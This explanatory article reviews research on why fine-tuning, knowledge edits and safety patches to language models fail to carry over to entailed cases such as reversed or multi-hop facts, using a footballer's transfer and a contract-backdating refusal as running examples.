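# Why narrow fixes to language models miss cases they logically cover

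## What a narrow fix is and what it should cover

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly computing which word is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on a vast body of writing, but after training some of its facts are out of date and some of its behaviour is unwanted. Retraining the whole model for each fault would cost far too much, so developers use patches, which are changes to a trained model meant to correct one fact or one behaviour. Most facts and rules apply to many more cases than the few examples a developer writes down, and a good patch has to cover those cases too.

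In the summer of 2023 the footballer Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, a change that Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use as an illustration. A model whose training text ends in 2022 still names the Paris club. Suppose that its developer trains it until it completes the sentence "Lionel Messi's club is" with "Inter Miami". Other answers ought to change at the same time:

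- Inter Miami's squad includes Messi, and the Paris squad does not.
- Messi plays in Major League Soccer, the North American league, and no longer in the French one.
- His club has its home ground in Florida.

His birthplace, his national team and the club he played for in 2022 ought to stay as they were.

The other patch concerns behaviour. It is January, and a user asks a model to put a December date on a contract that nobody has signed yet, so that the tax office will count the deal in the old year. The National Law Review describes a real case of this kind, *United States v. Micke*, in which the papers for an investment of January 1983 bore a date in December 1982 and brought the defendant an undeserved tax deduction. The appeals court upheld a conviction for criminal fraud. The developer collects requests like this one, writes a refusal to each, and trains the model on the pairs. Here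 too more ought to change than the examples show:

- The model should refuse when the other party to the contract makes the request.
- It should refuse to put a deceptive date on an invoice or a medical consent form.
- It should refuse to help with the same deception by a technical route, such as resetting the clock on the computer that records the signature.

The model should not refuse every request that involves an earlier date. Backdating is usually legal if the parties disclose it and act in good faith, according to JD Supra, a legal commentary site. When much time has passed, *Guidelines for Backdating*, from the law firm Farrell Fritz, suggests stating the actual signing date openly, followed by "but effective as of" the earlier date. Refusing to draft that clause would make the model less useful without making it safer.

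An entailed case is one that does not appear in the patch but must change if the patched fact or rule holds. Carry-over is the extent to which a patch also corrects its entailed cases. Over-reach is any change the patch causes in cases that the fact or rule does not cover.

### How developers change a trained model

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine which words it produces. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the weights. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to the text y when it follows the text x. Fine-tuning works to reduce the quantity

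L = −log p(y | x),

which is large when the wanted text is improbable and falls towards zero as its probability approaches one. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower L. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats the whole calculation.

In the football patch, x is "Lionel Messi's club is" and y is "Inter Miami". Major League Soccer appears nowhere in the formula. If the answer about the league also changes, that is because the two answers depend on some of the same weights. No step of the procedure derives what the new answer implies. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that a model's original training uses a fixed body of text, so it never requires the model to bring old beliefs into line with new ones. They see little reason to expect that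 a few more steps of the same training will make it do so.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate finished answers. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on generated articles, stories or reports that take a fact or principle as given, such as a few thousand invented match reports in which Messi plays for Miami. The developer may adjust every weight or, to reduce computing costs, use LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and trains only those.

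Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but without giving the model answers to imitate. The model writes its own answers, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model that developers train on human judgments. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes replacing some of those judgments with written rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts safety fine-tuning, by supervised examples or by reinforcement learning, as a core component of modern language models.

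Knowledge editing aims to change a single stored fact. Its methods treat the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Lionel Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain), and replace the object. Most compute a small change to the weights, some by altering particular layers that appear to store facts, others by training a second network to predict the right change. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that leaves the weights unchanged and keeps a list of edits beside the model. A small classifier predicts whether a new question falls under any of the edits. If it does, a separate network answers using that edit; otherwise the original model answers. This design handles separately when an answer should change and what it should change to, whereas a change to the weights has to solve both problems together. Unlearning is training meant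 to remove particular knowledge, whereas most editing replaces it.

Finally, prompting does not change the model. A user or developer writes "Messi joined Inter Miami in 2023" in the model's input, above the question. Researchers say the model then has the fact in context. The effect ends with the conversation, but until then the new fact and the question are in the same text.

### Five kinds of test case

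Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. They add that the hard cases lie near the border of that scope. Some are questions inside it that take some reasoning to answer, and others are questions outside it that look as if they belong inside. Later work on editing mostly uses the terms portability and locality. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) explains both with an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister. Portability requires the model to name Akshata Murty as the prime minister's wife, and locality requires it to still name Jeremy Hunt as chancellor.

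*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) includes other names for the same thing, causal relationships and reversed relations under portability. A single score for all of these cannot show how far from the patch a model begins to fail, so the table below separates four kinds of entailed case, in order of distance from the patch, and adds one that the patch does not entail. The contract column assumes that the developer meant to teach the model not to help anyone deceive others about when a document was signed.

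| Kind of case | Football patch | Contract patch |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "Which team does Leo Messi turn out for these days?" Inter Miami. | "Could you make it look as if we signed this before Christmas? The tax office mustn't know." Refuse. |
| Logically equivalent statement | "List Inter Miami's players." The list includes Messi. | The training examples came from buyers. Now the seller asks for the same false date on the same contract. Refuse. |
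| Direct consequence | "Is Messi still a Paris Saint-Germain player?" No. | A user wants a false signing date on a patient's consent form, to mislead an inspector. Refuse. |
| Consequence that needs a further fact | "In which league does Messi play?" Major League Soccer, because Inter Miami plays there. | A user who wants the tax office to take a contract for last year's asks how to set a computer's clock back before signing on it. Refuse, because signing software may take the date from that clock. |
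| Case outside the patch | "Which club did Messi play for in 2022?" Paris Saint-Germain, as before. | A user wants a contract with its true signing date and an openly stated earlier effective date. Help, as before. |

The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer questions that start from B and ask for A. It affects the equivalent statement, which seems like the easiest case after a change of wording because it describes the same fact from the other end. Questions that combine two or more facts, like the one about the league, are called multi-hop questions.

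Whether an edit should remove the old answer depends on the relation. A footballer has one club at a time, so Miami replaces Paris. But a person can have many siblings. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an edit that adds an invented brother to the musician Prince, after which the model must still name Tyka Nelson as his sister. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts how John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a general form of this difficulty in 1969. They called it the frame problem, the problem of deciding which conditions an event leaves unchanged. Testers therefore need to choose cases outside the fix as carefully as the entailed ones. Asking for the capital of Peru after the football edit is a very easy test. The question about the player's club in 2022 is a better one, because it keeps the same player and relation and changes only the date.

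### Strict entailment and likely consequence

If X is Y's sibling, then Y is X's sibling. No discovery about them could make the first statement true and the second false. This is strict entailment, in which the truth of the premises is "necessarily sufficient" for the truth of the conclusion (*Logical Consequence*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). Some logicians would reserve the word "entailment" for arguments that are valid by their form alone. That would exclude the step from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin", which depends on what the family words mean. There is no reason to be so strict when testing patches, since anyone who understands the words can see that the conclusion must hold.

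Cohen and colleagues list Messi's country of residence among the facts that his change of club modifies. This is only a likely consequence, because a player can sign for a club abroad without moving house. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. If we learned that Messi commutes, we would drop the conclusion that he moved house but keep the conclusion about his league, which is strictly entailed and so can't be cancelled by adding information.

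The difference determines what counts as a failure. A patched model that places Messi in the French league is wrong, but one that leaves his house in Paris may only be guessing poorly, since it hasn't contradicted anything. Hase and colleagues show how easily the right answer can become unclear, even to a careful human. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it isn't clear whether it should call both American or both Canadian. If it learns that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, it should change its estimate of the chance that the animal is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. They also point out that two rational agents may draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they started with different beliefs, so a tester who doesn't know a model's other beliefs cannot always tell a faulty inference from a sound one.

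Patches that only retract a fact have this problem more than most. For example, "Messi no longer plays for Paris" rules out one club but leaves every other club possible. The cleanest tests use consequences that follow necessarily from the patch and any other facts the question needs, and the tester checks beforehand that the model knows those other facts. A model that doesn't know which league Inter Miami plays in will miss a question about Messi's league no matter how well the patch worked.

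### Why a behavioural patch needs a stated rule

Other truths follow from a factual claim such as "Messi's club is Inter Miami", but nothing follows from a refusal in the same sense, because a refusal is neither true nor false. The logic of duties and permissions has long faced the same difficulty, called Jörgensen's dilemma. It seems that one thing can follow from another only if both can be true or false. Commands can't be true or false, yet some plainly seem to follow from others.

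The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes a common solution, which is to distinguish a norm from a statement about a norm. An official who says "You may park here for one hour" grants a permission, while a passer-by who says the same words reports one, and the report can be true or false. The same distinction applies to the contract patch. "Under the developer's rule, the model should refuse this request" is true or false, and a tester can derive it from the wording of the rule and a description of the request.

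Testers need to limit which cases they derive from a rule. Standard systems of deontic logic hold that whatever follows logically from a required act is also required, which leads to Ross's paradox. A duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, which a person could fulfil by burning it. Testers can avoid such puzzles by counting as entailed only requests that fit the rule's description. The rule also needs to state its exceptions. A novelist who asks for a forged contract as a prop in a story deceives nobody, but a rule that mentions only false dates would wrongly cover the request.

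Without a stated rule, a developer cannot derive what a fix should cover, because the training examples fit many rules. Every example in the contract patch fits "do not help anyone deceive others about when a document was signed", but also fits "do not write a past date into a contract", "do not help anyone cheat the tax office", and "refuse when a request mentions a contract and an earlier date". These rules give different results on other cases. The rule about tax would allow the consent form, and the rule about past dates would block the honest effective date. The developer should add examples that separate these four rules, but any finite set of examples will still fit more than one rule.

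OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this as a weakness of ordinary safety training, in which developers use their written safety standards to label examples as good or bad, then train on the labels alone, so the model has to "reverse engineer" the intended behaviour. OpenAI's remedy is to train the model on the text of the standards as well. Testers need that text either way, because they can't determine what the patch should have covered without it. Published statements of intended behaviour help to some degree. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes guiding a model by clear rules from cultivating its judgment, and the more a developer relies on judgment, the more often reasonable testers will disagree about which cases a fix should cover.

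### Why carry-over matters for safety

Before a model's release, testers look for dangerous behaviour and find particular instances of it, each produced by a specific prompt and set of documents. The developer then trains the model against those instances. After release, users bring other documents and purposes, and nearly everything they ask lies outside the training examples. The released model's safety therefore depends mostly on how it behaves in cases that neither the testers nor the developer saw.

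Longer lists of examples help, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of safety training at the AI company Anthropic, says that a developer cannot list and train on every scenario in which a model might misbehave. It considers direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training). But when a failure is one sign of a wider problem, it warns that training directly on that failure may fix it without fixing the wider problem.

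Such a patch also makes the test that revealed the fault less useful. Before the patch, a bad answer to the backdating request was evidence about how the model handles requests to deceive in general. Once the developer has trained on that request, a good answer shows little beyond the effect of that training. If the model would still help falsify the consent form, the developer has one fewer way to find out.

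## Experiments on reversing a trained fact

Since 2023, researchers have tested for the reversal curse by training models on invented facts in one order and testing them in the other. An invented fact can't have been in a model's earlier training data, so the researchers know which order the model was trained on.

### The original experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave the phenomenon its name. For their first experiment they had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a description that fitted nobody else. One of them, Daphne Barrington, is the director of a virtual-reality work called "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of these people the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, as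 a hint that facts of this kind can be turned round. The researchers fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and then questioned it in wordings that the training data did not contain. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
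| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is low partly because the test required an exact match, and a long description is harder to match exactly than a name.

A model that answers wrongly may still have become more likely to give the correct name, so Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name after each description with that of a random name from the training set. They found no statistically significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes. More data did not help either. With 100 facts in each group and 100 paraphrases of each fact, a small GPT-3 scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. The failure also occurred with other training settings and with Meta's Llama models.

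Another of their experiments is closer to a behavioural patch because it uses instructions. The researchers wrote 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about a favourite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web". In one training set, each instruction gave the question and then the answer, the order in which they would be used ("answer this question with that answer"). In the other, the answer came first ("answer with that answer when you see this question"). Both versions prescribe the same behaviour. For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also showed the question followed by its answer, so the model saw those instructions carried out. The test used the remaining 100 pairs, for which the model had seen only the instruction.

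Llama models of three sizes gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time when the instruction had put the question first, but less than 7% of the time when it had put the answer first. Even those few successes were probably luck, since a model could sometimes get the right answer by choosing any trained answer that suited the topic. A thousand worked examples did not close the gap. A developer can therefore train a model on a correct and complete instruction, and the model may still not follow it because the instruction mentions the response before the situation. This is limited evidence about safety training, because each instruction covered one question, whereas a rule against deceptive backdating covers a whole class of requests. The models also date from 2023, and the newer re-tests described below use facts, not instructions.

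The experiment with real people suggests that the reversal curse affects ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, which establishes that the curse exists. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. They then asked it to name a child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 pairs. GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though one success in ten attempts was enough to count. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. The researchers could not check which facts appeared in GPT-4's training text, or in which order. The pairs also came from GPT-4's own successes in one direction, which biased the comparison in favor of that direction. And GPT-4 may have failed in some cases because OpenAI trained it to avoid revealing information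 about private individuals. Llama models without any such training showed a similar gap, which makes that last explanation less likely but does not resolve the other two problems.

### The same fact in the prompt

When a fact is in the prompt, the same models reverse it easily. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 a sentence linking a name and a description, preceded by three worked examples, and asked for the link in the other order. Across four model sizes and both kinds of fact, accuracy was 100% in seven of the eight tests and 96.67% in the eighth, which used the smallest model.

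This control shows that the models can process the reversed questions, write the names, and apply the rule that if A is B then B is A. They fail only when the link between name and description has to come from their weights. The control doesn't show whether the weights contain nothing useful for the reversed question or contain something that the question doesn't elicit.

### When reversal succeeds

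Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found a setting in which trained facts do help with reversed questions. They fine-tuned six open models on the same invented celebrities and added a multiple-choice test. When the training facts put the name first, every model did badly on open questions that gave the description and asked for the name, scoring between 0.3 and 3.9 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer. But when the same models could choose from four names, they picked the right one 65% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

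The most likely explanation is that the answer options put the name into the prompt. A model can then recall the description that goes with each name and compare it with the question, which uses the fact only in its trained direction. In support of this, Lin and colleagues found that when they asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts began with a name.

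Description-first facts gave the opposite result, which fits the same explanation. Models trained on them scored from 85 to 94 on open questions such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies". But when they had to pick the composer, Uriah Hawthorne, from four names, they scored between 22% and 31%, close to guessing. Starting from the names did not help, because training had taught the models to produce names from descriptions and never descriptions from names. One fine-tuned Llama wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the piece and then chose him.

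Lin and colleagues tried to remove this weakness by further training. They increased the passes over the data from 3 to 20 and, separately, added multiple-choice questions with answers about a new group of invented people. The added questions improved results for the new group, but performance on the original people stayed near chance.

### Re-tests on newer models

Recent models still show the reversal curse. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned three conventional language models on facts about parents and children, people and their descriptions, and general relations between things. The newest, Qwen-3.5 with 4 billion weights, correctly answered 81% to 100% of questions in the trained direction and 0% to 3% in reverse. Llama 3.1 had the highest reverse score of the three, at 15.9%. Qwen-3.5 is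 built for reasoning, but the test limited its answers to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which left it little room to reason before answering.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without fine-tuning them. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the missing item and tested whether it could supply the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The researchers then asked four questions about each fact without the passage, two in the order of the article and two in reverse, and counted the fact as known only if the model could answer all four. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed on 25% to 33% of the facts. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when a model had to produce the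 answer, but no harder when it could choose from options, as Lin and colleagues also found.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, narrowed the gap. Together with the built-in reasoning of newer models, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, with especially large gains for rare facts and reversed questions. It may help in the same way as multiple choice, because a model that has written down candidate names can check each one in the trained direction.

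The two studies measure different things. Wikipedia facts may appear elsewhere on the web in both orders, so the results of Calderon and colleagues show how much of the problem remains after training on a large, varied body of text. A patch is more like the experiment by Jeon and colleagues, in which a model is trained on a new fact in only one order and still almost always fails to reverse it.

### Training on reversed text

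If models learn a fact only in the order they see it, developers can also train them on the reverse order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. They tried reversing the order of tokens, of words, of words with names kept intact, and of random chunks of text. When names are kept intact, a sentence that begins with "Cruise" and ends with his mother's name, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", is reversed to begin with her name and end with his. This trains the model to produce the son's name after the mother's.

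On reversed name-first facts about invented celebrities, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights improved from 0% to 89.7% when its training included reversed text that kept names intact, and to 99.0% when that text instead reversed the order of random chunks. Reversing a description-first fact requires the model to produce the description. On this task, the name-preserving method reached 6.0%, compared with 4.0% for ordinary training. The random-chunk method reached 70.0%. Its chunks could be up to 25 tokens long, so many descriptions stayed in readable order.

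The models learned to produce what they had practised producing, as an artificial task with made-up code words shows. Reversing the training text word by word gave 95.8% accuracy on two-word names but 2.0% on five-word names, because the model had practised the longer names backwards. Keeping the words of each name in their original order gave 100% at every length.

Golovneva and colleagues also used biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's name. After name-preserving reverse training, a model gave the correct full name 99.0% of the time when it was given all six biographical details, but 0.0% of the time when it was given only the birth date. Even if some people shared a birth date, that would not explain a score of zero. In the reversed text the name comes after the other details, so the model had learned to produce it from all of them together. Training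 that adds the missing direction can therefore still fail on questions that give fewer details than the training text did.

Training with random chunks reduced general ability only slightly. A model with 1.4 billion weights trained this way averaged 48.8% on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for a conventional model trained with the same amount of computation.

### Training models to fill in blanks

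Some training objectives hide words anywhere in a text and have the model restore them from the words on both sides, instead of having it predict the next word. A model trained this way on the sentence about Daphne Barrington must sometimes restore her name from the title of her work, which is roughly what it has to do to answer the reversed question.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, isolated the effect of the training objective using GLM models, which can learn either by predicting the next word or by filling in blanks. After training on the same name-first facts, the models that predicted the next word scored 0% in reverse, while those that filled in blanks scored 88% at the smaller size and 74% at the larger. The researchers then adapted fill-in-the-blank training to Llama models, and reverse accuracy rose from 0% to about 70%.

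The adapted method, which trains a model to restore hidden words, did much less for other kinds of reversal. On description-first facts, it raised the probability of the right answer without noticeably increasing the number of right answers. Lv and colleagues also trained a Llama model on solutions to school mathematics problems and tested it on reversed problems, which give the result and leave out one of the starting numbers. These problems take several steps of inference to solve, and the method raised accuracy only from 5.3% to 6.5%.

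Masked diffusion models generate text entirely by filling in hidden words, which they can do in any order rather than from left to right. On facts about parents and children, Jeon and colleagues measured reverse accuracy of 44% and 48% for LLaDA, and 50% and 54% for Dream. They point out that the training objective alone does not explain these scores. A model trained on "A is B" learns to fill the blank in "___ is B", but the reversed question is "B is ___", so what the model learned in one position has to carry over to another.

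They found that, in a very small model, this carry-over depended heavily on how the model represents the positions of words. With everything else the same, reverse accuracy was 11.5%, 43.1% and 99.8% under three common schemes. So some carry-over does occur once the model has practised predicting A from B, but it can also fail when the wording of the relation changes. *DiffER* (2026) describes a diffusion model that had near-perfect recall on questions like "Who is A's parent?" but did much worse on "Whose child is A?", which asks for the same person.

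### Two directions stored as two entries

A remedy could lead a model to store a fact once, in a form it can use in both directions, or to store it a second time for the reverse direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) set out to distinguish these two possibilities. They showed models many facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that the relation is reversible, but withheld the reversed versions of a test group of facts.

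The experiments compared ordinary next-word training with two remedies. The first, masked language modelling, hides random words and trains the model to restore them from the words on both sides. The second keeps an ordinary next-word model but trains it to write out each complete sentence after seeing a copy with some words hidden.

In the fact "femp are more dangerous than glon", the researchers call femp the source and glon the target. A reversed question supplies the target and asks for the source. The last column of the table gives the result when they kept the remedies the same except that they never hid the source.

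| Test facts | Next-word training | Masked language modelling | Copy with hidden words | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two remedies used different pretrained models for the nonsense words and the celebrities, so these scores do not show that one objective is better than the other. The last column is more informative, because reverse accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets when the source was always visible. The models still saw source and target together in training and had to predict other parts of the sentence, but they never had to predict the source from the target.

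Coda-Forno and colleagues found the same dependence in the forward direction. They trained a masked model without ever hiding the target word, then asked it to fill in that word in sentences otherwise identical to those in training. It scored 0%. They connect this to how developers commonly fine-tune chat models, counting only the model's answer towards the loss. Details in the user's request can then influence the answer without the model learning to produce them reliably later.

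The researchers next recorded the internal activity of the models that had succeeded, just before they answered, once for a fact and once for its reverse. If the models used the same stored record for both directions, the two patterns should have been more alike than those of unrelated facts, but they remained far apart.

The models might still have used a fixed conversion, in which the same step leads from any fact to its reverse. To test for this, Coda-Forno and colleagues computed the difference between each fact's pattern and its reverse's pattern, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish these differences from those between separate facts. For the models trained with hidden-word copies, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from differences between unrelated facts. For masked language models, it mostly confused reversals with differences between facts about the same source.

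These findings are consistent with the models storing two separate entries, one for each direction. They don't prove it, because the classifier could detect only linear patterns and might have missed a more complicated conversion between directions. The models had learned more than that the two words belong together, since none completed the false opening "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that distinguishing the two directions in this way could be called generalization at the level of behaviour.

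Reversed text and hidden words both worked as remedies because they gave the model practice at producing the source from the target. Without that practice, the benefit disappeared. The successful models had learned the missing direction in training rather than acquiring a general ability to infer it from the direction they already had.

### Reversal without practice in the missing direction

One result is partial evidence against this conclusion. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented marriages. The training data included facts such as that Alice's husband is Bob, along with statements that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice and that the name of Bob is Bob. Neither addition gives new information about the couple. When asked who a husband's wife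 was, the model named the correct woman in about 50% of cases, compared with almost none when it had trained on the marriages alone.

This counts as partial carry-over in an ordinary next-word model, because no training example gave Bob's name and asked for Alice's. It fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model must learn to predict the source, since Alice is the answer to one of the added questions. The carry-over is also fragile and depends on the exact wording. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but 10% when they were three-token names. When Ma and colleagues replaced the sentence about the wife of Alice's husband with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reversal, and by the end of training it answered that Bob's wife is Bob about 60% of the time.

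Another approach is to change the model's design. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) built a model that learns to predict internal representations instead of words, and it overcame the reversal curse without reversed data or hidden words. That may help people who build new models, but it does not help a developer patch an existing one. Ma and colleagues' method can be used on existing models, but whoever writes the extra sentences has to know in advance that someone will ask about a wife.

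## Experiments on combining trained facts

Reversing a fact involves a single relation, but many consequences of a patch depend on at least one more fact. The question about Messi's league is a two-hop question, the simplest kind of multi-hop question. The first fact links Messi to a middle term, here his club, and the second links the club to its league, which is the answer. A model can write out a chain of thought before answering, or it can answer silently, without writing anything first.

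Real facts are poorly suited to testing whether a model can combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" in the same texts so often that it answers correctly without working out the year. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training. Invented facts avoid the problem more completely, because the experimenters decide what appears together.

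### Two invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They invented 693 trios of two spouses and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The training data stated the marriage and the birthplace in separate documents, with 30 paraphrases of each. The test question was "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

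A model could fail this test simply because its training included no two-hop questions. So for 450 of the trios, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, once with a chain of thought and once without. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 trios, where the training data included only the two separate facts.

All four models recalled the single facts, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, they scored at chance. The researchers also measured how probable the two open models, Llama and Qwen, found the right city. Throughout training, they gave the right answers about as little probability as answers shuffled at random among the questions.

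Changing the mix of training examples did not help, and neither did two more invasive repairs. One trained the opening facts into earlier layers of the network than the closing facts. The other pushed the model's internal activity towards the missing spouse while it processed the question. The models had learned to answer two-hop questions about the 450 worked trios, but they had not learned a method they could apply silently to other trios.

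### When silent combination works

Balesni and colleagues then found three conditions in which models did combine facts silently. In one, each training document stated both the marriage and the birthplace, and Llama scored above chance. This may not be reasoning in the usual sense, because when "Russ" and "Showing" occur in the same document, training can link them directly, without going through Hay. The effect persisted when a few extra details about the couple separated the two facts, but accuracy fell when facts about three other trios came between them, and fell to chance with ten.

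Llama also scored above chance, without any fine-tuning, when the prompt contained both facts among those of ten other trios.

The remaining condition is the most relevant to patches. The researchers taught Llama an invented fact involving a real thing, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-hop questions that also required a fact from its earlier training, such as who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, Llama recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time, but it answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. Missing knowledge of the old facts explains only some of these failures.

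Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one old fact made such a difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained small models from scratch on facts about abstract symbols. The training data contained every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions used only some of them. With enough training, the models answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts had already appeared in other two-hop questions. The models later made progress on questions whose first fact had only appeared alone. But if the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance however long training went on.

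According to Zhang and colleagues, learning a fact on its own trains a model to state it, but not to look it up from a middle term the model has just worked out internally. When they trained the upper layers to do this lookup, using only single facts, the models improved on the questions they had failed. The invented birthplaces in the experiment with Russ and Hay had never been the last step in a chain of facts, whereas ordinary text probably uses the fact of who created Scala in many ways. This difference would explain both results, though nobody has tested the explanation on those models.

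The football patch resembles the case with one old fact. Messi's new club is an opening fact, and the model may have learned the club's league long before. Some silent carry-over to the league is possible, but 20% is far from reliable. If Inter Miami changed leagues and the developer patched that instead, the new fact would be the closing one in any question about Messi's league, the case in which the small models failed completely. A real patch also has to override an old answer, whereas the invented people had no earlier spouses or favourite languages.

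### The same information in training and in the prompt

The experiments above differ in both where the facts are and how much else the model has to read. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents, then gave the original model the same documents in its prompt, or a large sample of them when the set was too long. Both versions answered the same questions without a chain of thought, and the researchers counted whichever of several possible answers had the highest probability as the model's choice.

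The model scored nearly 100% on reversed facts about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities when the documents were in its prompt, but nearly zero after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always chose names it had been trained to produce, regardless of the description. Lin and colleagues had found much better multiple-choice results for such facts, but their prompts listed the options, unlike the prompts here.

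The syllogism test used 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model had to pick the statement about troff and yomp that followed from the pair. It had some success after fine-tuning on the statements, perhaps because a few valid syllogisms match simple word associations. It did much better when the statements were in the prompt.

A larger test, closer to ordinary knowledge, used 110 real categories of animals and objects. The researchers replaced the words with nonsense and wrote 2,200 short articles about the categories. A model might read that gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and that abmes are rony (warm-blooded), and then have to conclude that gruds are rony. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better overall than fine-tuning on them, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals, probably because related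 facts gave indirect support. For example, an article saying that eagles have wings makes it easier to guess that eagles are birds.

The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles gave only the larger category each one belonged to. The model had to infer everything else from that larger category. It did poorly after fine-tuning, and putting the articles in the prompt hardly helped.

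Putting the articles in the prompt does not fix every failure. A smaller Gemini model did worse on syllogisms with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Nonsense names also made long prompts much harder to use, so the experiments may underestimate how well models would use a prompt about real people. The main comparison used only one family of models, but the large gap on reversed celebrity facts agrees with the results from GPT-3 and Llama.

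### Training on written-out inferences

If a model can draw a conclusion from facts in its prompt but not from facts it learned in training, a developer can have it draw the conclusion from a prompt and then train it on the result. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also produced "zax are shorter than trillips". They also gave a model the whole set of documents and asked it for everything that follows from one document combined with the rest. They then added the resulting text to the training data and fine-tuned the model on all of it.

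The additions raised performance on reversed celebrity facts to about the level reached with the documents in the prompt. They also improved performance on syllogisms, and in many of the category tests the fine-tuned model did better than the original model with the articles in its prompt. Inferences drawn across the whole set of documents generally helped most. Splitting documents into single sentences after adding the inferences also helped. A likely reason is that a sentence is easy to predict when it comes right after its paraphrase, so the model learns little from it.

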